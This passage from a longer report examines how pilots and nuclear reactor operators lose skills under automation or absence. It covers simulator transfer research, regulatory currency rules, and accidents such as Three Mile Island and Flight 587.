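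Pilots may misjudge whether they need practice. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought automation had weakened their manual flying. But in an American experiment that Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite, pilots rated their skills more highly than their simulator performance justified.

### Pilots who had been away

Not flying at all affects a different set of skills. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared three groups of eight pilots. One group met the FAA's requirement for recent flying. The second had last flown an Airbus A320 or Boeing 737 between 6 and 12 months earlier, and the third between 12 and 24 months earlier. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, divided into seven scenarios, and explained their thinking along the way.

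The pilots who had been away remembered how an aircraft behaves, what a normal flight looks like and where the high ground is around Phoenix. They had more trouble with the automation. Those who had been away longest more often selected the wrong autopilot mode or could not remember how to select the one they wanted. Some knew that the flight management computer held a piece of information but could not find the page. The pilots who had been away also gathered information and made estimates a little more slowly, and they took five to eight seconds longer to act when a controller asked for a change during the climb.

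These lapses rarely had serious effects. Every pilot flew a stable approach and landed, although two who had been away for more than a year forgot to call for the landing checklist. One pilot from that group admitted to having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

Operating the automation is thus a skill that fades, and a pilot returning from a long absence may need to relearn it more than flying by hand. But the scenarios mostly involved managing a flight with the automation on, so they provide little evidence about hand flying.

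Some faults were just as common among pilots who were flying regularly. Half of the 24 pilots incorrectly programmed a holding pattern, the loop that an aircraft flies while waiting for permission to continue. The three groups did not differ in how often they made this error or in how carefully they planned their fuel while waiting. During the descent, 13 pilots did not use the speed brakes a second time until the aircraft prompted them, and the 11 who acted sooner came from all three groups.

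Lubold and colleagues might have blamed these faults on absence if they had tested only the pilots who had been away. The results also show a weakness in rules that count recent flights, because a pilot can fly every week without having to program an unusual holding pattern.

Eleven of the pilots who had been away returned five months later. Four of the six who had programmed the holding pattern wrongly the first time now got it right, apparently because they remembered their mistake. What they learned in a single simulator session had lasted five months, at least for an almost identical exercise. Mental arithmetic held up less well. Five pilots agreed to a controller's request during the climb, and three of them miscalculated how fast they needed to climb.

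The study had only eight pilots in each group, four in each type of aircraft, so it can suggest which skills are vulnerable but cannot measure how fast they fade. Differences between the groups may also reflect how good the pilots were before they stopped flying.

### What happened in the pandemic

Thousands of pilots lost practice at once during the pandemic. American pilots reported a lack of proficiency to a national safety database once in the eight months before March 2020 and ten times in the next eight months, according to research by Rajee Olaganathan described in Fortune (2021). The ten later reports were all about landings. These numbers are tiny, and pilots who had heard warnings about rusty skills may have become more willing to report them.

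Pilots who lose practice may also start to avoid flying by hand. The *French Safety Study on the Low Activity Period*, published by France's aviation safety regulator, DSAC, includes a report from a pilot who had been making one return trip a fortnight. The pilot no longer dared to disengage the automatic systems, and hesitated even when the captain offered to watch more closely so the pilot could practise in good weather. If losing practice makes pilots reluctant to fly by hand, those who most need practice may be the least likely to benefit from a rule that only permits it.

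Flight recorder data does not depend on what pilots choose to report. *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* (2022) covers 123,140 flights by one international airline. The airline's software flagged an event whenever a recorded value, such as speed or rate of descent, crossed a set limit. *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots' reporting rate*, by Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, breaks down most of the same events by type. Together, the two papers' counts give the following rates.

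| | June 2019 to January 2020 | February to September 2020 | October 2020 to May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82,819 | 26,128 | 14,193 |
| All events per 10,000 flights | 352 | 508 | 365 |
| Warning signs of running off the runway | 164 | 255 | 211 |
| Warning signs of losing control | 70 | 100 | 41 |

The overall rate rose by 44 percent at the start of the pandemic and then fell almost to its old level. The airline also scored the severity of each event by how far the flight had strayed beyond the limit, with a fixed score of 100 for the most urgent warnings, such as an alarm for approaching terrain. Li, Nichanian and colleagues (2023) found in *What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring?* that these scores rose at the start of the pandemic, but the rise did not last into the third period.

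If a shortage of flying had been the only cause, the third period should have been the worst, because the airline operated even fewer flights then. Li and colleagues attribute the recovery to the resilience of the pilots and the airline's safety system. The airline had introduced extra training and new operating measures, which could have made up for the missing practice. The remaining flights may also have gone to a smaller number of pilots who flew fairly often. The published figures do not link events to each pilot's recent flying, so they cannot show what caused the recovery.

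Warning signs of running off the runway had not fully returned to their pre-pandemic rate by the third period, when they were still 29 percent more common. Landing requires precise hand control and good judgement of speed and height, so lost practice would be most likely to show there.

Changes in traffic could have produced much of the initial rise even if pilots had lost no skill. With so few planes flying, controllers could offer crews a shorter route to the runway, which gave the crews less time to slow down and descend. Nichanian and colleagues cite a study of Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, where traffic fell by 90 percent while the proportion of unusual approaches, such as those flown too high or too fast, rose by about 50 percent.

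Other conditions also changed during the pandemic. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed less effective training and the transfer of pilots to unfamiliar aircraft among the new safety problems. Crews also had new health procedures to follow. The flight-data study did not account for weather, and its three periods covered different seasons.

Several of these causes could combine in a single incident. In September 2020 an Air France A318 descended below a safe height on its approach to Paris. AeroInside's *France A318 at Paris on Sep 12th 2020, descended below safe height* lists the factors that French investigators thought might have contributed. The crew chose a fast approach on a shortened path without a specific briefing, and the monitoring pilot did not call out the deviations. The investigators also mentioned the exceptional circumstances of the crew's flying at the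 time.

The airline's data show that safety margins shrank when flying was disrupted. This is consistent with skill decay, but the data cannot show how much of the change was due to it. To isolate the effect of lost practice, researchers would have to compare pilots who had flown different amounts but were making the same kind of approach at the same airport in similar weather.

Nichanian and colleagues cite research suggesting that pilots returning to work quickly regained manual flying skills but took longer to recover their ability to manage information and workload. Similarly, pilots in the simulator experiments had more trouble keeping track of the flight than steering the aircraft.

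### What regulators asked for

Regulators recognised the problem well before the pandemic. In Britain, the CAA's *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) concluded that crews of highly automated aircraft lose manual flying skills. In 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on real flights when conditions were suitable, but airlines were free to decide how much hand flying to allow.

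In 2016 the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, found that the agency could not determine how often airline pilots flew manually. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice on manual flying had changed what pilots did, or which pilots were going without practice.

The FAA has since broadened its approach with its 2022 guidance on flightpath management, which covers planning and checking the aircraft's path as well as controlling it. Lubold and colleagues based their research on this guidance. But *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, December 2025) again described automation as reducing pilots' opportunities to practise and weakening their skills.

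Airlines already have much of the equipment needed to measure hand flying. Flight recorders store pilots' control inputs, and Lubold and colleagues recorded the altitude at which each pilot in the simulator switched on the autopilot. An airline could use similar data to count each pilot's minutes of hand flying. Part of the obstacle is trust, since pilots may see monitoring as a threat, and the main system for analysing the recordings keeps them anonymous.

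A count of minutes would also have to distinguish between kinds of hand flying. Casner and colleagues judged that following the flight director by hand probably does not keep a pilot's instrument skills sharp. For that, pilots have to switch the flight director off. To practice navigating without the map, they would also have to stop relying on the flight management computer.

Real flights are a good place to practise hand control. On a clear day, a captain can switch off the autopilot at little risk and switch it back on if necessary. But hand control lasts fairly well without practice, and Casner's pilots had much more trouble diagnosing failures, which is hard to practise on real flights. No airline would show its pilots a false airspeed with passengers on board, so pilots have to practise for that elsewhere.

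## Flight simulators: what carries over to the aircraft

In a simulator, an instructor can show pilots a false airspeed as often as they need to practise, and a stall hurts nobody. The case for replacing real work with simulators is also strongest in flying, where regulators accept them for nearly all of an airline pilot's training on a new aircraft and researchers have been measuring their value since the 1940s. If these simulators could not keep people competent, we could hardly expect more from the cruder ones that many other professions use.

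### Aircraft hours saved

The transfer effectiveness ratio is the number of aircraft hours that simulator training saves, divided by the number of hours spent in the simulator. Suppose students usually need 45 hours in an aircraft to reach the standard for a licence, but only 40 if they also spend 10 hours in a simulator. The ratio is (45 − 40) / 10, or 0.5. A ratio of zero means that the simulator saved no time in the aircraft. A negative ratio means that students needed more aircraft hours after using the simulator, which is called negative transfer. The ratio can exceed 1, because a student who fails a landing in the simulator can restart it immediately, without having to fly round for another attempt.

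Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured how the ratio changes with time in the simulator. They randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a Link GAT-1, a basic trainer for light aircraft, alongside their lessons in a Piper Cherokee.

| Simulator hours | Students who passed | Average aircraft hours to pass | Aircraft hours saved | Ratio for all simulator hours | Ratio for the added hours | Cost per student |
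|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 45.42 | | | | $999 |
| 3 | 13 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $934 |
| 7 | 9 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $962 |
| 11 | 10 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 | $1,010 |

The first three simulator hours saved 5.16 hours in the aircraft, an average of 1.72 each. The next four saved another 1.64 hours, or 0.41 each, and the last four saved 0.17 each. The average for all 11 hours, 0.68, is about four times what each of the last four saved.

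The costs in the table use Povenmire and Roscoe's prices of $22 an hour for the aircraft and $16 for the simulator, instructor included. At those prices, another simulator hour is worth buying only if it saves at least 0.73 of an aircraft hour (16/22). Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth hours. A student who spent 11 hours in the simulator cost slightly more to train than one who never used it.

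Later hours in the trainer probably save less flying time because students first learn the skills that can be learned well there, such as holding a height and heading by the instruments. They have to learn most of the rest in the aircraft. Povenmire and Roscoe also estimated that students needed about 25 hours just to be introduced to everything in the final test, however fast they learned.

The exact figures are less certain than the pattern. They cover only students who passed, and the pass rate ranged from 93 percent in the three-hour group to 59 percent in the 11-hour group, though that difference could be due to chance. In 1969 the same researchers had found that 11 hours in the same model of trainer saved 11 hours in the aircraft. On a comparable measure, the later experiment found a saving of 7.2 hours. Chance could explain the smaller saving too, but the researchers suspected that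 instructors had lost their enthusiasm for trainers that often broke down. Instructors also tended to keep the trainer for days of bad weather, by which time many students had finished most of their lessons in the aircraft.

The ratio therefore depends on both the simulator and how people use it. In *Incremental transfer and cost effectiveness of groundbased flight trainers*, Rantanen and Talleur reviewed 19 studies spanning 56 years and found it hard to draw clear conclusions about how best to use these devices.

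Even the students with the most simulator time needed almost 38 hours in the aircraft, and each extra simulator hour was replacing less flying. A good ratio shows that a simulator can replace some flying, but not that it can replace all of it. However, these students were complete beginners in a basic trainer, while airline pilots learning a new aircraft already know how to fly and use far better simulators.

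### Fidelity and cockpit motion

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the real system, including its cockpit layout, control response, outside view and motion. Somerville, Lynar and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Reality Flight Simulation*, note that pursuing realism has made some simulators more expensive than the aircraft they stand in for, even though basic mock-ups can teach effectively.

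How closely a simulator needs to match the real equipment depends on the task. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, describes an experiment in which 60 Army trainees learned to operate a missile launch control station on a working panel, a panel without power or a reproduction. All three groups forgot about the same amount and needed about the same amount of retraining. An employer could probably maintain memory for a fixed sequence of switches very cheaply. Landing in a gusty crosswind is different, because the pilot has to react to what the aircraft does.

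The most expensive simulators stand on moving legs that tilt and shake the cockpit. AVweb's *Simulator Training* describes a 2012 meta-analysis by de Winter and colleagues, which found no evidence that this motion improves how people later fly a real aircraft. Benefits appeared when the analysis also included experiments that tested people in simulators. Motion seemed to matter for beginners learning to cope with outside disturbances and for aircraft that are hard to keep stable, such as helicopters, but not for experts learning to manoeuvre an aeroplane.

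An earlier meta-analysis found that aeroplane pilots benefited from simulator motion by only 0.16 standard deviations, but it pooled seven experiments, so few that the true effect could be zero or large enough to be useful. People may not notice much about the motion. In a 1976 experiment that AVweb also describes, researchers randomly reversed the direction the cockpit banked, and no participant noticed, even when asked about it afterwards.

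The results for experienced pilots matter most to a competence rule, since the rule is meant to maintain skills people already have. Bürki-Cohen and Go report in *The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* that in two earlier studies, motion did not improve the training of pilots who knew the aircraft, provided the simulator had a modern visual system. Airlines might therefore be able to give pilots more frequent practice by using cheaper simulators that do not move. However, De Winter and colleagues suggested that motion might help even experts with engine failures on takeoff and sudden changes in wind, because automation leaves them little practice at controlling a disturbed aircraft by hand.

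Testing people in real aircraft is expensive, so researchers often test them in a second simulator instead, a method called quasi-transfer. Somerville and colleagues had students fly a simple square pattern on a flat-screen simulator. The 46 students who had already trained with a virtual-reality headset did almost one standard deviation better than the 60 who had not. But the training and the test used the same software and controls, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with them. Earlier experiments with virtual reality had produced effects from −1.67 to +1.82 standard deviations, so some trainees may have done worse than they would have without the headset.

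### What regulators accept

American regulations once allowed simulator training to supplement training in the aircraft, but not to replace it completely. In 1980 the FAA began allowing the most advanced simulators to be used for all the training, testing and checking it required, according to its *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006).

To fly a particular airliner, a pilot needs a type rating, a qualification for that kind of aircraft. The FAA grades full flight simulators from A to D, with D the most advanced. Under the current rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix H to Part 121*, pilots can do almost all their flight training and checking in a Level C or D simulator. They still have to inspect a real aircraft inside and out, gain experience on normal airline flights, and pass any line check they need, an assessment during such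 a flight. A pilot's first landing in the real aircraft can therefore be with passengers on board.

European regulators call this zero-flight-time training and allow it only for pilots with enough experience of airliners or similar aircraft. Pilots need 1,500 hours or 250 flights if they train in a Level C simulator, but only 500 hours or 100 flights if they train in the more advanced Level D. *Approval of Airplane ZFT Type Rating Training Courses*, from Jordan's aviation regulator CARC, contains the same thresholds. These regulators thus let a better simulator make up for some missing flight experience.

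Newly qualified pilots in the United States first work on normal flights under the supervision of a check pilot, an experienced pilot whom the airline authorises to assess others. An FAA rule notice on GovInfo requires at least four complete flights, with the new pilot at the controls for at least two. Pilots must also complete 100 hours of airline flying within 120 days of passing their test, to consolidate what they have learned. These rules require pilots to take part in real flights while they are still getting used to the aircraft.

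The rule for staying current is much easier to satisfy without flying. Under 14 CFR 121.439, set out in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, airline pilots may not work as required crew unless they have made three takeoffs and three landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. They may do all of these in a simulator on the following conditions:

- The device is a full flight simulator of Level B or higher that the FAA has approved for takeoffs and landings.
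- An appropriately qualified person occupies every required crew position.
- The crew operates it as if on a normal flight, without using the function that moves the aircraft instantly to another position.

The last condition makes the simulator less efficient, because the crew cannot jump from one landing to the start of the next approach.

Pilots who miss the deadline must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, again in either the aircraft or a simulator. At least one takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. At least one landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline is authorised to use, and at least one must end in a full stop. The check pilot must then certify the pilot as proficient, and can ask for more manoeuvres first. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes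 this as routine for relief pilots on international flights, who seldom get to land. During the pandemic, airlines sent many domestic pilots to do the same.

A pilot can satisfy the 90-day rule in a simulator, although the rule sounds as if it requires real flying. It is also a narrow test of competence. It does not mention the autopilot, and three ordinary landings would not show whether a pilot could navigate without the flight management computer.

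The FAA still requires some real flights. Captains need line checks in the aircraft, and even instructors who teach in Level C and D simulators must regularly fly or observe scheduled flights. Observing is a weak form of participation, since an instructor can watch from behind the crew without making any decisions.

### Practising for surprises

A pilot who has to regain currency knows from the regulation that an engine will fail on at least one of the three takeoffs, but real failures come without this warning. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams that tested how much this difference matters. In a simulator, they gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that matched their training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies arose in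 unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

Geven's explanation was that the usual drills do not let pilots practise recognising the many forms an emergency can take. Casner recommended varying the exercises and sometimes surprising pilots.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested similar advice in 2018 with 20 airline pilots in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. All the pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Half of them knew in advance what would fail and repeated each exercise several times in a row. The others knew only that something would go wrong, and for them the researchers varied the order of the failures, their timing, which engine failed and the wind.

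Every pilot then faced a new combination of failures. The right engine gradually lost most of its power during takeoff, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to keep up their speed or use very little power, a solution that neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable training. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

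Varied training did not seem to make pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another test, the airspeed indicator gradually became inaccurate, and both groups took about equally long to find this fault, which neither had practised. Varied training had probably given pilots a better understanding of how an aircraft behaves when its engines produce unequal power. Teaching operators general strategies for unforeseen faults, as Bainbridge suggested, may therefore help only with faults that share a principle with the ones they have practised.

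The pilots were tested soon after practicing, in the same simulator. The result shows that how instructors use a simulator can make a large difference within a single session, but not that the benefit lasts or carries over to an aircraft. Each group also had only ten pilots, so the true difference could be much smaller.

### Wrong habits and missing data

Simulator practice can also teach people to do the wrong thing. On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, flew into the wake of a Boeing 747 shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side until the tail fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

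The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2004 that these rudder movements were unnecessary and excessive. It listed two contributing factors, the design of the aircraft's rudder system and parts of the airline's training programme. In one simulator exercise, pilots were told to expect the wake of a large aircraft, and the simulator then rolled violently. Its software suppressed the pilot's controls at first, so the roll became extreme whatever the pilot did. The investigators thought the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what a wake does to an airliner and encouraged an aggressive response. A simulator has no tail fin, so pilots could repeat the exercise without discovering that such a response could break one.

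The link between the exercise and the accident is inferred, but some evidence supports it. A captain who had flown with the first officer years earlier said that the first officer had used the rudder in a similar way in another aircraft's wake and had cited the training to defend it. Many other pilots took the same course without such an accident, so the exercise was at most one cause among several.

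Stalls posed a different problem, because simulator designers lacked the data to reproduce them. In a full stall, the airflow breaks away from the wings unevenly, and the aircraft may shake or suddenly drop one wing. Designers base a simulator's behaviour on recordings from test flights, but they had few recordings of full stalls because taking a large airliner deep into one is dangerous. Airlines mostly taught pilots to recover at the first warning of a stall, before the simulator became unreliable.

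In 2009 the captain of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up, and the crash killed 50 people. Congress passed a law the next year that required airlines to train pilots to recover from stalls. The FAA issued a rule in 2013 that included full stalls, but gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. In 2016 it set new standards for how simulators had to reproduce full stalls. *Academic upset training*, from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, defines this kind of "extended envelope" training as simulator exercises that may go beyond the conditions in which flight data have confirmed the simulator's behaviour.

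This history shows a limit of simulators, but not that live practice would be better. A pilot may go an entire career without a real stall, so an imperfect simulator may be the only practice available. Letting people make more of the routine decisions would do little to prepare them for events like these.

### Learning a skill and keeping it

Most of this evidence concerns people learning something new. For a competence rule in an automated job, the question is whether people who never fly could stay fit to fly an aircraft by practising only in a simulator. Airline pilots' everyday record cannot be used to test this, because they normally do both. The published flight data from the pandemic cannot be used either, because it did not record which pilots had kept up their landings in simulators.

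Some older experiments come closer. Gawron reports that Sitterley tested people on landing a simulated space vehicle after four months. Those who had rehearsed with a static display had no crashes and no significant loss of skill. Sitterley and Berge ran a related experiment on flying a spacecraft into orbit. They found that people became markedly worse at procedures after only one month without practice, while their hand control held up fairly well for three months. A single warm-up improved performance, and people were proficient again after five warm-ups.

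These results suggest that simple rehearsal can preserve a skill for a few months, even without live practice. But the final tests were also in simulators, so they could not show whether people would have performed as well in a real vehicle. Four months is also short compared with the years someone might spend supervising a reliable machine.

Wilson studied a longer gap, comparing 15 naval pilots who were current, had not flown for one year or had not flown for two. In simulated carrier landings, pilots who had been away for a year did slightly worse than current pilots. The study found no further decline after a second year, but with so few pilots it could easily have missed a moderate one. It also did not test whether simulator practice during the absence would have helped.

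Even practice in a real aircraft may not be enough if it is separate from the job. Caines and Danoff compared military pilots who had regular flying duties with others who flew only to maintain their proficiency. The pilots without flying duties had more weaknesses in everything from takeoff to navigation and landing, especially in tasks that involved processing a lot of information while controlling the aircraft. Those who had flown only for proficiency for two years or more did worse than those who had done so for less time. They were flying real aircraft, so a lack of fidelity can't explain the difference. They may have flown too little, or their flights may have lacked the demands of real missions. Gawron's account of the study does not separate these explanations.

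Another option is to let skills fade and restore them when people need them. After surveying Army pilots, Wright suggested that excusing them from flying and retraining them later would produce better-qualified pilots at lower cost than the existing flying programme. In a study by Seltzer and McBrayer, commercial pilots who had lost proficiency regained it after only 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

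European regulators use a similar approach for pilots who have been away from flying. Under EASA's *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, a type rating is normally valid for one year. If it lapses, a training organisation assesses the pilot and decides how much refresher training to give. EASA expects the amount to increase with the time since the pilot last used the rating. The pilot must then pass a proficiency check. This approach works only for someone with a planned date for returning to the cockpit.

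## Nuclear reactor operators, who rehearse accidents but must also work real shifts

Reactor operators must keep their emergency skills current because an accident can begin on any shift, yet almost none of them will ever face a serious one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires them to rehearse accidents, mostly on simulators. It also requires them to work a minimum number of real shifts, and simulator hours do not count towards these. Airline pilots, by contrast, can satisfy their 90-day rule entirely in a simulator.

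### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the cooling system but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought this meant the valve had closed.

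Emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the cooling system's pressure, so the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded later that year that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. They had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely. They practised for a few days a year at the reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox's simulator in Virginia, which had different controls from their own. The simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, which is what the operators saw that morning.

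A crew at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, had already faced the same fault in September 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so the core was unharmed. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send out clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The incident gave one crew live practice with a fault that a simulator could have let every crew rehearse.

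In 1982 Congress ordered the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and testing. The NRC rewrote its rules for operators in 1987, and plants came to train their crews on simulators that copied their own control rooms.

### What operators rehearse

The current rules, eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), call such a copy a plant-referenced simulator. It must include the plant's operating consoles and let crews use the plant's own procedures. The company that runs the plant must test the simulator throughout its life and correct any differences it finds. When trainees use the simulator to gain the experience they need for a licence, its reactor model must match the most recent fuel load, because a reactor responds differently as its fuel changes.

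The simulator must respond realistically to accidents, but only those "to which the simulator has been designed to respond". Such a simulator would have helped at Three Mile Island only if somebody had thought to include a stuck valve with a rising pressurizer level. Bainbridge's objection that no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault therefore applies to plant-referenced simulators too.

Licensed operators go through repeated requalification programmes, each lasting up to two years. The table shows the standard requirements and the separate rule on shifts.

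| Requirement | Minimum frequency | Where operators can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination | Once in each programme | On paper |
| Operating test | Every year | Mainly on a simulator |
| 12 exercises, including startup, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power | Every year | Plant or simulator |
| 15 exercises, including a broken steam line, a misplaced control rod and failed nuclear instruments | Every two years | Plant or simulator |
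| Seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts | Every quarter | Plant only |

An exercise is required only if it fits the plant's design, and senior operators can get credit for directing an exercise instead of handling the controls. With the NRC's approval, a plant can also replace the standard list with a programme based on a systematic analysis of its operators' jobs.

US crews typically spend a week in training every five or six weeks, so they use the simulator much more often than the list requires. The yearly rehearsal it requires seems too infrequent on its own, given how quickly people lose procedural skills such as CPR. Crews also have written emergency procedures in front of them, so they have less to remember.

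The company normally sets and marks its operators' requalification tests, so it has some influence over how demanding the competence rule is in practice. The NRC can inspect these tests or give its own.

### Why real shifts as well

The minimum of seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about 11 percent of a full-time job. Operators who fall short lose their active status. Before resuming their duties, they must work at least 40 hours in the position they will fill, under the direction of an active operator. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and every required shift turnover, when the outgoing crew briefs its replacements.

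Part 55 does not explain why operators must work these shifts, but the tour and the turnovers suggest that the purpose is partly to keep operators familiar with the current state of their plant. A simulator copies the control room, but it does not automatically show that a pump is out for repair this week or that an alarm has been giving false warnings since Monday.

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues observed control rooms for *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (2000). They found that the operators' main difficulty was working out which unusual readings and alarms mattered, rather than spotting one odd reading on an otherwise quiet panel. At any time, many readings and alarms looked unusual for harmless reasons, such as maintenance, so operators needed to know what was happening in the plant that day to interpret them.

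Teamwork is a less convincing reason for requiring real shifts. Crews practise together in the simulator, and the operating test can assess whether someone works well in a control-room team. The shift rule also does not require operators to work with the same colleagues each time.

Another possible reason is that real responsibility makes people more careful, or more hesitant, in ways that a simulator cannot reproduce. To count a shift, an operator must hold a position that requires a licence and be "responsible for the duties covered by that position", so watching a colleague is not enough. This rule is consistent with the idea but provides no evidence for it.

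The shifts are unlikely to preserve the ability to handle an accident. The reactor runs steadily during most of them, and an operator can complete the required minimum without changing the reactor's power or making a difficult decision. The NRC also seems to think that operators who stop working shifts mainly lose track of the plant's condition, rather than their skills. It lets those who have kept up with requalification return after 40 supervised hours, even if they have not worked a shift for years. That is long enough to catch up on the state of the plant, but probably not to rebuild a complex skill that has badly decayed.

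To get a licence, trainees must make five significant changes to a reactor's power. Since 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has let them make all five on a plant-referenced simulator. It thus accepts that someone can learn to control a reactor without having controlled the real one, yet it requires regular shifts in the real control room afterwards. This makes sense if the shifts are mainly meant to keep operators up to date on the plant.

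As Gan and Gan point out, rules of this kind count practice and test proficiency at fixed intervals. They do not specify how well people must perform without the usual automated help, or for how long. An operator could meet the quarterly minimum while relying on automatic controls throughout.

Plants could test whether working real shifts helps operators keep their skills. Some instructors and managers hold licences but work too few shifts to keep them active, and they must still requalify and pass the yearly operating test. Researchers could compare their results with those of active operators, accounting for the extra time instructors may spend in the simulator. They should also test both groups in the plant itself, since a simulator test would not show whether someone had lost track of the plant's current condition.

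### Crews facing unfamiliar accidents

Researchers have tested whether trained crews can cope with accidents that differ from the usual exercises. In the late 2000s, an international study tested 14 crews, each with three licensed operators, in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway. Its main purpose was to check how well specialists could predict the crews' errors.

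A broken tube in a steam generator lets radioactive water leak into the steam system, and the crews had to work out which generator was damaged and isolate it. In the harder version, a steam line broke first and the radiation readings that normally identify the problem were missing. Later in that version, a relief valve kept leaking after the crew tried to close it. The panel correctly showed the valve as open for seven crews, but showed it as closed for the other seven.

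| Task | Time limit | Crews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the damaged steam generator, standard version | 20 minutes | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the damaged steam generator, harder version | 25 minutes | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off the leaking valve, shown as open | 5 minutes | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off the leaking valve, shown as closed | 5 minutes | 7 of 7 |

The last result resembles what happened at Three Mile Island almost three decades earlier. But the crews had only five minutes to discover that the panel was wrong, so their failure does not show that they lacked skill. Like the pilots whose airspeed readings were all false, they had a hard problem and poor information. They also had to use computer screens unlike the control panels at their own plant, which may have slowed them down.

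A later American study avoided that problem by testing four crews on their own plant's simulator. In one scenario, the main coolant pumps lost the cooling for their seals, and none of the crews acted in time to protect them. Four crews are too few to show how common such failures are, but the result suggests that unfamiliar screens do not fully explain the difficulties at Halden.

Operators still need to think in such cases, even with written procedures. For a 1994 NRC report, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis observed up to 11 crews from each of two plants handling two difficult emergencies across 38 simulator runs. The procedures did not fully cover some of the situations that arose, and crews coped by working out for themselves what was wrong and planning ahead. People who can only follow the steps would therefore fail in some of the accidents for which a competence rule is most needed.

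All these crews came from working plants, so they had both simulator training and live practice. The experiments therefore show that having both does not guarantee success in an unfamiliar accident, but they cannot measure how much each contributes.

### What real accidents can show

Very few real accidents have tested the present system. Since Three Mile Island, US commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without another core melting. This is encouraging but is consistent with a wide range of meltdown risks. If meltdowns happened on average once every 1,300 reactor-years, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 4,000. Engineers also improved equipment and emergency procedures after 1979, so the record cannot show how much of the improvement came from training.

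Smaller events show that qualified crews can still make serious mistakes. In March 2010 an electrical fault caused a fire and shut down the reactor at the Robinson plant in South Carolina, where operators worked under both the simulator rules and the shift rule. A few hours later, the operators started a second fire by resetting a protective relay before anyone had isolated the fault.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows a limit of practice on real shifts. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system that can work without pumps. After the tsunami cut off the power, managers believed for hours that the condenser was cooling the reactor, when it had largely stopped working. The Japanese government's investigation committee found that none of the operators on duty had experience running it. Their ordinary shifts had given them no practice because normal operation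 did not require the system. A realistic exercise or a regular test of the real equipment might have helped more than extra shifts.

### Reactors designed to need less human help

New reactor designs raise the question of whether a plant that can handle accidents automatically still needs such well-practised operators. The NRC partly answered this in *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a set of rules known as Part 53 that took effect on 29 April. Part 53 is an alternative to the existing rules for future commercial plants.

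Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains that Part 53 has special rules for "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", whose designers can show that the plant meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident. These plants can use "generally licensed" operators, whom the NRC does not license individually. Other plants under Part 53 still need individually licensed operators, but can base their staffing on an analysis of what the plant requires. Under the older rules they would need an exemption to do this, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

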